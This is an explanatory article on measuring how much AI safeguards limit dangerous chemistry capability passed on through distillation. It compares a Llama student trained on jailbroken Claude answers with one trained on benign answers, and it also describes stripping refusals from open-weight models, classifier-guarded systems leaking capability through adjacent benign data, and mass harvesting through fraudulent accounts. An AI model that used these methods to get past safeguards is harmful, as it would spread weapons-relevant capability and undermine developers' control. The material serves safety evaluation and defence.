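# Estimating safeguard effectiveness by fine-tuning on jailbroken and benign data

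## What is being estimated, and why a stand-in is needed

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models available, add safeguards to stop them from giving dangerous help, for instance with making weapons. They may train the model itself to refuse certain requests, or add external safeguards such as output classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's answers and block dangerous ones. To measure how much dangerous help these safeguards prevent, an evaluator would ideally compare the model with an otherwise identical version that has no safeguards, but evaluators outside the company rarely have access to one. One substitute uses a second, weaker model. The evaluator trains one copy of it on dangerous answers from the frontier model and another copy on harmless ones, then compares how well the two copies do on dangerous tasks.

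Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, using two models from 2024 that have long since been overtaken. The frontier model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the weaker one was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. On eight tasks about chemical weapons, training Llama on Claude's answers about such weapons closed 50.9% of the gap between the original Llama and Claude, while training it on Claude's answers about ordinary organic chemistry closed 33.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the safeguards give some protection, since using only harmless data cut the gain by about a third. But about two thirds of the gain was still available from answers Claude gives to anyone who asks.

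### Why harmless answers raise a dangerous skill

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which here are questions paired with answers. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its answers become more like the examples. When the examples come from a stronger model, the process is called distillation, which *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) defines as a student model replicating the capabilities of a more powerful teacher by training on the teacher's outputs. Distillation is common and mostly legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that whoever writes the questions can target specific skills by choosing which ones to ask and how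 many.

School mathematics provides a harmless example of how much a student model can learn from a teacher. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 0.76% of a set of grade-school word problems before training. Training on questions with bare answers raised this to 3.43%, while training on worked solutions from three commercial frontier models raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Most of the gain therefore came from the worked steps. Worked solutions helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the student scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on bare answers. The starting score below 1% on grade-school problems probably also reflects that the model had not learned to set out an answer, so some of the gain may be ability it already had but could not show.

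Training on harmless chemistry can make a model better at harmful chemistry because the two use many of the same skills. Suppose a teacher refused every question about croissants but freely answered questions about puff pastry, yeast doughs and oven temperatures. A student trained on those answers would make better croissants than before, without having seen a croissant recipe. A safeguard that judges each answer by the danger in that answer would have no basis for blocking the one about puff pastry.

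The chemistry results fit this account. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same student on subjects at various distances from the dangerous tasks. Training on inorganic chemistry closed 11.2% of the gap, organic chemistry without synthesis 28.6%, and harmless organic synthesis the 33.7% already mentioned. The answers in the distant subjects were similar to the others in length and format, so the student was not just learning a frontier model's writing style. The type of chemistry text also mattered. In a related experiment, training on open textbooks produced no gain, while training on harmless answers from Claude closed 38.8% of the gap.

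It is less clear exactly what the student learns. On one task, none of its answers described a correct overall approach before training on harmless data, and 11% did afterwards. On another, that share fell from 23% to zero. These numbers are rough, with 40 answers per task, but they suggest that training adds some knowledge and overwrites some, while making the student better at chemistry in general.

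Kaunismaa and colleagues sort models by willingness and capability in the slides that accompany the paper. Open-weight models are willing, because users can remove their refusals, but not very capable, while safeguarded frontier models are capable but unwilling. A distilled open-weight model is both willing and capable. The student in the experiment was a version of Llama already altered never to refuse, so its scores almost entirely reflect its capability rather than its willingness.

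### The missing comparison

The effect of a teacher model's safeguards is the dangerous capability they keep out of a student model, measured as the difference between two students. One student is trained on data from the teacher with its safeguards in place, so it learns only from the answers those safeguards allow. The other is trained on data from the same teacher without safeguards, which answers everything.

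Anyone with an account can test the safeguarded model. Testing what happens without safeguards requires the unsafeguarded model or its closest real equivalent, a helpful-only model, which is an internal version that the developer has trained to answer every request. Kaunismaa and colleagues had no unsafeguarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though several of them work at Anthropic, which makes it. They instead used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safeguarded model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The jailbroken answers stand in for those an unsafeguarded Claude would have given.

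Five letters keep the quantities apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | Result in Kaunismaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| B | Score of the student after training on answers the safeguarded teacher gives freely (the benign-data run) | 33.7% |
| J | Score of the student after training on harmful-domain answers from a jailbroken teacher (the jailbroken-data run) | 50.9% |
| U | Score the student would reach after training on an unsafeguarded teacher's answers (the unsafeguarded-data run) | unknown |
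| G | Uplift gap, J minus B | 17.2 percentage points |
| E | Safeguard effect, U minus B | unknown |

Uplift here means the student's improvement over its own score before training. Both runs start from the same untrained student, so the gap between their scores is also the gap between their uplifts. The evaluator measures G and wants E. The two are related by

$$E = G + (U - J)$$

so the whole error of the method, leaving aside noise and faults in the scoring, sits in the last term: how much more, or less, the student would have learned from a teacher that needed no jailbreak. If U and J are equal, the 17.2 points are the safeguard effect. If they differ, the estimate is off by exactly that difference, and its direction depends on what the jailbreak does to the quality of the answers.

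J exists only because a jailbreak worked, so Claude's safeguards did not stop Kaunismaa and colleagues from getting the harmful answers. B describes a person who cannot jailbreak the teacher, or cannot do it often enough to fill a training set. E is therefore the value of safeguards that hold. The same safeguards protect very little against someone who can collect thousands of jailbroken answers, however large the gap is.

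Some outsiders ask for the missing model, but access is uneven. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send queries and read answers but not examine the model's internals. They also get little time; two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company could offer a helpful-only model, or switch off the classifiers, and still keep the model's internals closed. Evaluators could then estimate what the filters contribute. But a helpful-only model would also help a malicious evaluator, for example with a cyberattack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice.

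Some evaluators can already compare a model with and without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave the American and British governments' AI testing bodies a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Evaluators of open-weight models can remove the safeguards without anyone's permission and test both versions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents such tests, in which effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as safeguarded models grew larger but rose once the safeguards were removed. Evaluators who tested only the safeguarded versions would have missed this widening gap. A stand-in is needed when the model is a closed frontier model and the evaluator has only the public version.

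### Training data and direct answers

Safeguard effectiveness can mean two things, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on the other. The first is how far safeguards stop a person from getting a dangerous answer out of the frontier model, which evaluators study by trying to break the safeguards and counting how often they succeed. The second is how far safeguards limit what another model can learn from the frontier model's answers. B, J and their difference concern only the second.

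One of the experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues shows that a safeguard can be good at blocking direct harmful answers and still give little protection against training on a system's harmless answers. Anthropic had built a demonstration system that guarded a model with classifiers, and it withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks with few general successes. It was also extremely strict, refusing 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions that Kaunismaa and colleagues first tried. With a different set of harmless questions, they still collected 4,035 usable answers. A student trained on these closed 49.0% of the capability gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on harmless answers from the same system without the classifiers. The two question sets differed, so the small difference between these results isn't meaningful, but the classifiers clearly did almost nothing to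 protect against this kind of training.

The opposite case is also possible. A teacher whose safeguards a simple jailbreak can bypass offers poor protection against direct use. The comparison of students might still yield a large G if the harmful answers taught much that the harmless ones did not, so a large G is not evidence that the safeguards are hard to break.

The harms also differ in kind. A person who jailbreaks a frontier model has to keep coming back to it, so the developer can notice, close the account or fix the weakness. A trained student runs on its owner's computers and no longer needs the teacher. The central worry in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, is that people can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

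### Who needs the estimate

Frontier developers need this estimate to decide where to spend effort. If G is large and a good guide to E, blocking harmful answers already keeps much harmful capability from student models, and making those blocks harder to break is worth the money. If G is small, better blocks on harmful answers will do little against distillation. The developer would then have to control who may collect answers in bulk or restrict harmless answers in neighbouring subjects. Such restrictions would hinder chemists and students, and the 99.92% refusal rate gives some idea of how much. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users before giving them access to advanced scientific help. They also note that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered attacks on the models and theft of their weights, but not the use of harmless answers to train an unguarded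 model.

The companies have since given distillation much more attention. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, likewise treats distillation as a safety issue. But reducing the harvested data does not necessarily make the student less capable. In the experiments with Llama, performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, and for such tasks even a small remainder of a large harvest might be enough. Measuring how much a defence reduces capability therefore requires training students and testing them.

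Anthropic has done this for one of its defences, which hides the model's full written reasoning and shows a summary instead. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on the October announcement, says that students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while students trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's students also did better with exact reasoning than with summaries, in coding and defensive security work. These comparisons have the same form as B against J, with the advantage that the developer holds both kinds of data and needs no stand-in for either.

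Government evaluators have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, often on the developer's own evidence. American agencies are already concerned about distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used it on a large scale against American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). An evaluator who knows only that a model resists jailbreaks cannot tell how much training on its harmless answers would strengthen another model. The stand-in gives a first estimate. If that estimate would change a decision, the evaluator has a reason to insist on a helpful-only model.

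Developers of open-weight models cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Kaunismaa and colleagues propose that these developers test for uplift before release and allow for improvements in frontier models. That allowance matters a good deal, because fine-tuning on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a later teacher, brought the same Llama model 71.1% of the way to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level, compared with 50.9% for the older teacher's harmful answers. For a release decision, the scores therefore matter more than the gap between them, because the developer needs to know how capable the student could become with the best teacher likely to appear while people are still using the student.

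## Setting up the two training runs

The gap between the two students measures the effect of the safeguards only if the two runs differ in subject alone, with the safeguards blocking the subject in one run and allowing it in the other. Both runs should use the same teacher and student, the same procedure for writing questions, the same number and length of answers, and the same training settings.

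Matching is easy when the evaluator controls the teacher. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. Jiang collected answers to 10,000 questions once and applied each defence to those same answers before training. *Imprinting* (2026), a study of what students pick up from differently trained teachers, also trained its students on identical questions, keeping only those that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once.

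An evaluator of safeguards cannot use the same questions in both training runs, because the comparison tests the effect of their subject. The closest substitute is to generate both sets of questions by the same procedure. For their safeguard comparison, Kaunismaa and colleagues had Claude generate both sets through the same series of steps, changing only the description of the subject it started from. They had another harmless dataset that taught the student more, but they did not use it here because they had built it differently and wanted the two runs to differ as little as possible.

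| Feature | What a mismatch does to the gap | In Kaunismaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The run with the stronger teacher scores higher | Matched |
| Student | The runs start from different levels | Matched |
| Question procedure | Harder or more practical questions may teach more | Same steps, but some hand-tuning of the harmless description |
| Number of answers | The larger set usually teaches more | Same target of 5,000; final size of the harmful set not reported |
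| Answer length | Longer answers carry more detail and tend to score higher | Same controls; resulting averages not reported |
| Training settings | One dataset may suit the settings better | Matched |
| Filtering | Each filter removes some useful answers | Different filters |
| Repeated training | A lucky or unlucky run passes for an effect of the data | No repeats reported |

The jailbreak is a further difference, and no amount of care removes it. Its effect is the U − J term in the error.

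### The mismatches that matter most

The hand-tuning is a small weakness. Kaunismaa and colleagues wrote a description of each harmless subject and revised it until the questions it produced matched what they had in mind. They don't mention doing this for the harmful subject. If the revisions improved the harmless questions, the gap came out smaller than it should have.

The number of answers in each set matters. In a separate experiment, the student was still improving on several test tasks at 10,000 examples, the largest number tried. An evaluator is more likely to run short of jailbroken answers than harmless ones, and would then underrate J. Cutting the larger set to the size of the smaller one avoids this.

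Length is harder to control. A student trained on answers of a certain length keeps writing at about that length regardless of instructions, so a length mismatch in the training data reappears in the test answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore controlled length in both. They aimed for about 6,200 characters and dropped training answers shorter than 3,000 or longer than 14,000.

Two of the researchers' side experiments suggest how much answer length can affect the result. Both used the same teacher, student and method of choosing harmless questions. The student closed 30.4% of the distance to Claude without length control, and 47.0% when the researchers adjusted the answers to match the length of a more elaborate set. Other details may have differed, but the subject did not change, and the 16.6-point difference is nearly as large as the entire 17.2-point gap attributed to the safeguards.

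Identical training settings make the comparison fair, but the gap between the two trained models may not hold under a different training procedure. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that differences between students trained on protected and unprotected answers can vanish after further training.

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce models with different scores, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of better data they had measured. They had already spent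 several weeks building new datasets to fix a problem that was mostly noise.

They give a formula for the number of runs each dataset needs. For a true difference Δ and a standard deviation σ between runs, an evaluator who wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per dataset. Their σ was 4.4 points. If the chemistry students varied as much, a gap of 17.2 points would need two runs on each side and a gap of 12.1 would need three. That is affordable. But the two scales are different, and nobody has published σ for this experiment. The error margins that Kaunismaa and colleagues report come from the spread among a trained student's test answers, and they say nothing about how a second training run would have turned out.

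Fine-tuning sometimes gives consistent results across runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports closely similar results from five runs on resampled data, though only for one model in one setting. Before interpreting the gap between the two students, an evaluator can check how much results vary by training one of them three times, which takes only two extra runs.

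### A student that does not refuse

A model that refuses a dangerous task can get the same score as one that cannot do it. On three biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), any response that does not exactly match the reference answer counts as wrong, including a refusal. On another, the developers also report accuracy with refusals excluded. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* avoids this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, which gives a score even if the model would refuse to answer. This method does not work for tasks that require a long written procedure.

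Refusals would distort a comparison of two students as well as lower both scores, because training changes how often a model refuses. Every model tested in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) became more willing to give harmful answers after fine-tuning. The size of the change depended partly on the random seed. One small Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Experiments in *DataShield* (2026) point to the reason. After training on harmless data, models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had become more inclined to comply.

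If the student could refuse, B would rise partly because training on harmless data made it more compliant. J would probably rise even more, since every example in the harmful set shows a model complying with a dangerous request. The gap between J and B would then reflect both willingness and skill, with no way to separate them. Both runs therefore start from the altered Llama, which never refuses.

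Removing the refusals might damage the model, and fine-tuning could then seem to teach chemistry when it was only repairing that damage. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks taken from published laboratory procedures, with answers scored from 0 to 8. The altered Llama averaged 0.81 and the original 0.87. After training on Claude's harmless answers, the altered model averaged 1.41. This gain of 0.60 points is ten times the drop from removing the refusals, so repair can explain only a small part of it.

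The check covers one student and one set of harmless tasks, and other models may do worse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing refusals typically cut performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms, and Llama lost about 7%. The method of removal may matter too. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes further training that brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. An evaluator who changes the student has to repeat the check. But both runs start from the same altered model, so moderate damage distorts the gap only if one dataset repairs it better than the other.

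### Keeping the test items out of the harmful data

The harmful dataset covered the same general subject as the test, so it could easily have contained the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues excluded the substances in their eight test tasks from the description of the subject. They then had a jailbroken Claude discard any question or answer that still mentioned one of those substances.

Without this step, the student could have scored nearly as well as Claude by memorising Claude's answers to the eight tasks. J would then have been far above 50.9%, but it would have shown little about how well the student could do tasks it had not seen.

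Removing the test items also changes what the experiment measures. For example, a teacher might refuse all questions about croissants, Danish pastries and pains au chocolat, while the student is tested on making croissants. If the harmful dataset includes croissant recipes, J measures how much the student gains from a teacher who explains exactly what they want to know. If it includes only the other two pastries, J measures how much the student learns about baking in general from the forbidden subject. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured something like the second quantity. The safeguard effect they were estimating must also exclude the test items, or U and J would describe different datasets.

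This is a reasonable choice for an experiment about transfer of skill, but safeguards are also meant to block requests about the particular weapon a person has in mind. The 17.2 points do not include the value of blocking those requests.

A filter for named items also leaves their close relatives in the training set. For example, someone who has read a good recipe for pain au chocolat has most of a croissant recipe. Kaunismaa and colleagues do not report how closely the remaining material resembled the test items, so J could reflect anything from broad skill to a small adaptation of an answer in the training set. An evaluator could reduce this ambiguity by grouping the harmful subject into families of similar items and removing every family that appears in the test from the training set.

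### Choosing the harmless data

Safeguards allow answers on many subjects, so the evaluator must choose which of them to train the benign student on, and this choice affects the result more than any other in the design. If the student were trained on restaurant reviews, B would be close to zero and the safeguards would look very effective. Training it on the most relevant material the safeguards allow the teacher to produce would make the same safeguards look much weaker.

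Kaunismaa and colleagues used the same question procedure for harmless subjects at various distances from the dangerous tasks, so comparing the subjects gives a measure of that influence. The average performance gap recovered (APGR), the share of the gap to Claude that training closes, ranged from 7.4% for the least useful subject to 33.7% for the one closest to the dangerous tasks. The dataset they built in a different way reached 38.8%.

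| Harmless training data | B | Gap when J is 50.9% | Share of J's uplift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least useful subject | 7.4% | 43.5 points | 85% |
| Closest subject | 33.7% | 17.2 points | 34% |
| Dataset built in a different way | 38.8% | 12.1 points | 24% |

All three rows use the same teacher, student and jailbroken-data run. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that safeguards stop most of the harmful learning, while one who saw only the last would put it at about a quarter.

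The first row is the least defensible estimate of what safeguards do. With safeguards, a teacher answers some questions and refuses others, and the harmless dataset represents everything it will answer. A person training a student can collect the most useful of those answers and has no reason to settle for a distant subject. B should therefore come from the most useful answers that the safeguards allow, which favours the closest subject. Kaunismaa and colleagues used the closest subject for their headline comparison.

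It is hard to judge from a subject's name how close it is to the dangerous tasks. One subject that looked fairly distant scored 16.9%, well above two that seemed closer. The researchers found that one of the eight tasks belonged mainly to that subject, so training in it was directly relevant. Several tasks also required general laboratory skills that many sciences teach. Overlap with the test is what matters, and the safest way to find it is to train a few small pilot students on different subjects before choosing one.

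The line between the two datasets also has to match what the safeguards block. Kaunismaa and colleagues removed answers from the harmless set if a jailbroken Claude rated them above 2 out of 5 for potential harm, even though the safeguards had let them through. This made sense for their main claim, that training on harmless material can raise a dangerous skill, because it ruled out doubtful material as the explanation. But this filter is stricter than the safeguards, so some answers that anyone could have obtained were left out of both datasets. As the researchers note, an attacker would keep those answers. To estimate the safeguard effect, it would be better to keep every answer the safeguards let through, and to report a second score with the doubtful ones removed.

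For the same reason, one benign dataset won't work for every set of safeguards. Anthropic's classifier-guarded system, for instance, refused nearly all of the original benign questions. An evaluator comparing two systems has to rebuild the benign data for each, and can then use B to see whether the stricter system withholds anything useful from the student.

Even within one subject, the choice of questions affects the results. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the items for the harmless questions, and the students closed between 30.4% and 44.2% of the distance to Claude. These runs had no length control, so their scores are comparable only with one another. The best results came from questions about simpler or better-known items, and the researchers suspect that Claude's answers about these were more reliable.

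Trying many harmless datasets and using the highest score as B can make the comparison unfair, even though an attacker would search the same way. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and if the harmful dataset gets no such search, B is the best of many attempts while J comes from the first. A fair version would search equally hard on both sides, choose the best datasets on one group of tasks, and measure the gap on another. That takes many training runs. The matched design of Kaunismaa and colleagues is a sensible alternative that needs fewer. It doesn't search for the highest possible B, but it produces B and J by the same procedure.

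It is less clear how much weight the last row of the table deserves. The dataset behind the 38.8% score covers much the same material as the one behind the 33.7% score, and the 5.1-point difference is not much larger than the standard error of 3.6 on the lower score alone. If training varied as much as it did in the Greek experiment, an evaluator would need about 16 runs on each dataset to establish a difference that small. The 12.1-point figure is best read as a sign of how much the gap can change when someone builds a similar dataset in another reasonable way. Evaluators should name their main dataset before training starts and publish the gap for at least two such datasets.

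### Control runs

B and J both assume that the student's improvement comes from the teacher. But training on thousands of long technical answers might help the student no matter who wrote them, by getting it used to the format or by undoing damage from removing its refusals. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this by having each student write its own harmless questions and answers and then training it on those. The students' texts came to 7.1 to 8.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), similar to the 9.7 million from Claude.

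They did this with four open-weight models. Training the models on their own answers improved them little and sometimes made them worse, while training them on Claude's answers closed between 24.7% and 38.8% of the gap to Claude. Practice with the format therefore explains little of the uplift.

The improvement might also come from publicly available chemistry. To test this, the researchers trained Llama on the open textbooks, which were written for high-school and undergraduate students, and its score fell by 4.6% of the gap to Claude's. The comparison was not quite fair, because the textbooks were continuous prose and Claude's data were questions with answers. So the researchers turned 7,043 textbook sections into answers, had Llama write a question for each, and trained it on the pairs. Its score showed no detectable change (−1.7% of the gap, with a standard error of 2.7).

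That rules out the format as the reason the textbooks failed, but it does not show that public information in general is useless. Textbooks explain principles, whereas the test asks for complete procedures, so detailed laboratory protocols or research papers might have taught the student more. Kaunismaa and colleagues say that frontier models "may uniquely enable" this kind of uplift, and two experiments with one collection of introductory textbooks cannot support a stronger claim.

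Some of the uplift seems to require no training. When the researchers put 20 of the harmless examples in the prompt and left Llama's weights unchanged, Llama closed 17.5% of the gap to Claude. Using 50 examples did no better. These tests lacked the usual length filter and used a somewhat different set of answers, so 17.5% can't simply be subtracted from 38.8%. But the result suggests that part of B comes from showing the student what a good answer looks like, which helps it use chemistry it has already learned.

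All of these controls used harmless material, so we learn more from them about B than about J. Some of J's advantage might come from training on the dangerous subject, regardless of who writes the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues do not report the control that would test this, a student trained on its own answers to the harmful questions. If that student improved more than one trained on its own answers to harmless questions, part of the 17.2-point gap would be due to the choice of questions, and an attacker with a non-refusing student can train it on harmful questions without the frontier model.

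## Scoring the two models and computing the gap

After training, both students attempt the same dangerous tasks, and the evaluator converts their written answers into B and J. This requires a grader to score each answer and a common scale for the scores, because a good score on one task may be a poor one on another.

### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues put every task on a scale that runs from the untrained student to the teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR) on a task is

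$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

where m is a model's average score, W is the student before training, F is the student after training and S is the teacher. Suppose a grader marks croissant recipes from 0 to 8. The student averages 1.0 before training and 2.0 afterwards, and the teacher averages 3.0. Training has closed half of the gap, so the PGR is 50%.

The measure comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the people. They trained a much larger model on the small model's imperfect labels and measured how much it outperformed the small one. In their formula, W was the small supervisor and S was the large model trained on correct labels. The large model trained on imperfect labels typically recovered about half of the gap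 between W and S on language tasks, but only about a tenth when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Distillation reverses this arrangement by making the teacher the stronger model, which changes what 100% means. For Burns and colleagues, it meant that the large model did as well as it would have with correct labels. In the chemistry experiment, it means that Llama does as well as Claude, a separate model, so a score of 50.9% doesn't measure how much more Llama could have learned. Scores can also exceed 100%. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on answers from Claude 4 Opus but kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as S, Llama reached about 180% on one task.

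Both runs share the same W and S, so the uplift gap on a single task simplifies to

$$G = \frac{m(F_J) - m(F_B)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

where the two students in the top line are those trained on jailbroken and benign data. The untrained student's score has dropped out of the top line, so an error in it affects G less than it affects B or J. The evaluator has to keep the same S throughout. Using a better model as S would lower every positive PGR even though no student had changed.

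### When student and teacher are close

The PGR is sensitive to grading errors when the untrained student and the teacher have similar scores, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Suppose that on a second baking task the student scores 1.0 before training and 1.1 afterwards, and the teacher scores 1.2. The PGR is again 50%. If the grader marks the trained student 0.1 too high, the PGR rises to 100%, whereas the same error on the croissant task would raise it only to 55%. If the grader marks the teacher 0.2 too low, the teacher and the untrained student have the same score, and the formula divides by zero.

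This problem also occurs in weak-to-strong experiments. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain accuracy to give more detail, because the differences in PGR between weak models were not informative.

Kaunismaa and colleagues deal with small distances by dropping some tasks. They keep a task only if the teacher's lead over the untrained student is more than four times the standard error of that lead, which is

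$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n_W}}$$

Here σ is the spread of a model's scores on the task and n is the number of answers graded. The rule uses only the scores of the teacher and the untrained student, so it drops the same tasks from both runs and cannot favour either.

The rule still allows some unreliable tasks. If a task only just passes, an error of up to two standard errors could put the true lead anywhere from half to one and a half times the measured lead. If that error was in the teacher's score, a measured PGR of 50% could be as low as 33% or as high as 100%. The rule also becomes easier to pass as the evaluator grades more answers, because the standard error shrinks. A task with a tiny lead can then qualify, and its PGR will be precise but describe a difference too small to matter. Requiring a minimum lead in raw points as well would prevent this.

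The average performance gap recovered (APGR) is the plain mean of the PGRs on the remaining tasks:

$$\text{APGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{PGR}_i$$

Every task counts equally, but the effect of a raw point on the average depends on the task. In the baking example, a raw gain of 0.1 adds 2.5 points to the two-task average if it is on the croissant task and 25 points if it is on the second task.

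A single extreme task can also change the average a lot. If all eight tasks counted towards the 71.1% for the student trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers, the task with a PGR of 180% contributed 22.5 of those points, and the other seven averaged about 56%. Burns and colleagues took the median across their 22 language datasets, which an extreme result hardly affects. With only eight tasks, an evaluator can publish each task's PGR for both students alongside the average. For the safeguard comparison, Kaunismaa and colleagues give only the averages.

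### Keyword rubrics and anchored comparisons

So far we have assumed that m measures how good an answer is. The chemistry answers are long procedures that nobody was going to test in a laboratory, so Kaunismaa and colleagues tried two ways of grading them from the text alone.

The older method is a keyword rubric, a list of technical details such as temperatures and materials that often appear in good answers. An answer's score is the share of the list that it contains. The lists came from earlier work on classifiers, in which researchers drew them from a helpful-only Claude model's answers. A rubric for croissants might include cold butter, 27 layers and an oven at 190°C. A recipe that mentioned all of these would get full marks even if it said to bake the dough before folding in the butter.

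In an anchored comparison, a language model compares the answer with a reference answer. The procedure has several steps:

1. A language model divides the task into three or four subgoals and decides how much weight each should have.
2. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the two answers on each subgoal, with instructions to put accuracy ahead of detail.
3. It gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 5.
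4. The evaluator subtracts the reference's score from the tested answer's score and adds 4, which gives a result between 0 and 8. A result of 4 means that the two are equally good.
5. The evaluator repeats this with other references and averages the results, so that a single false claim by the judge does less damage.

The references only provide a fixed point for comparison, so they don't have to be correct. For each task, Kaunismaa and colleagues chose ten high-scoring answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They wanted strong references because every decent answer would beat a weak reference by a wide margin, leaving the grader unable to tell good answers apart.

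They tested both graders, and used a simple rule, that the longer answer is better, as a baseline for agreement with human experts.

| Test | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% | not tested |
| Agreement with experts on which answer is better | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with the strength of the experts' preference | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

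For the first test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into Claude's answers, some obvious and some fairly subtle. The anchored comparison caught 50.9% of them, and 72.6% of the most obvious ones. (The student's APGR is also 50.9%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The choice of judge mattered a good deal, since the next best of the four models tested caught only 34.3%.

A grader that misses half the mistakes can still measure a gap of 17 points, provided it misses the same share of each model's mistakes. Suppose the untrained student makes ten mistakes in a recipe, the benign-data student eight, the jailbroken-data student six and the teacher two. Judged by mistakes alone, B is 25% and J is 50%. A grader that catches exactly half of each model's mistakes counts five, four, three and one, which gives the same PGR percentages.

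The percentages change if the grader misses a larger share of one model's mistakes than of another's. A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch. If the grader missed both of the teacher's mistakes but still caught half of every other model's, B would come out at 20% and J at 40%, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 20. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in the chemistry experiment.

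In the expert trial, specialists from Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, chose the more useful answer in each of 120 pairs, drawn from four of the eight tasks. At this sample size, the agreement rates have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the anchored comparison was clearly better than the rubric, but the rubric was not clearly better than counting characters. Counting characters did better than the rubric on rank correlation.

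The 88% agreement with the experts supports the anchored comparison only indirectly. In the trial, the judge compared the two answers with each other, whereas B and J come from comparing each answer with references. None of the answers came from a student trained on harmful data. Many pairs also compared an answer from Claude with one from a version of Llama, so the better answer may have been easy to pick. The researchers revised the judge's instructions after hearing from the experts and then tested the new version on the same pairs, which can inflate the agreement rate. That probably made little difference, because the original version had agreed with the experts 87% of the time.

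A test on harmless published procedures provides stronger evidence against the rubric. Kaunismaa and colleagues took expert-checked laboratory procedures from a chemistry journal and graded them as if a model had written them. In the anchored comparison, the articles scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8. But the articles and Llama's answers each contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, while Claude's contained 82%. The rubric rated expert-checked work no higher than Llama's, so it was measuring something other than quality. The researchers caution that these research-level tasks were probably harder for the models than the weapons tasks, so the test makes rubrics look worse than they are.

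The rubric seems to partly measure resemblance to Claude, whose family of models supplied the keywords. This is a particular problem in distillation, because a student trained on Claude's answers could pick up Claude's vocabulary without its accuracy. Consistent with this, the benign-data student that scored 38.8% on anchored comparisons scored 61.5% on the rubric.

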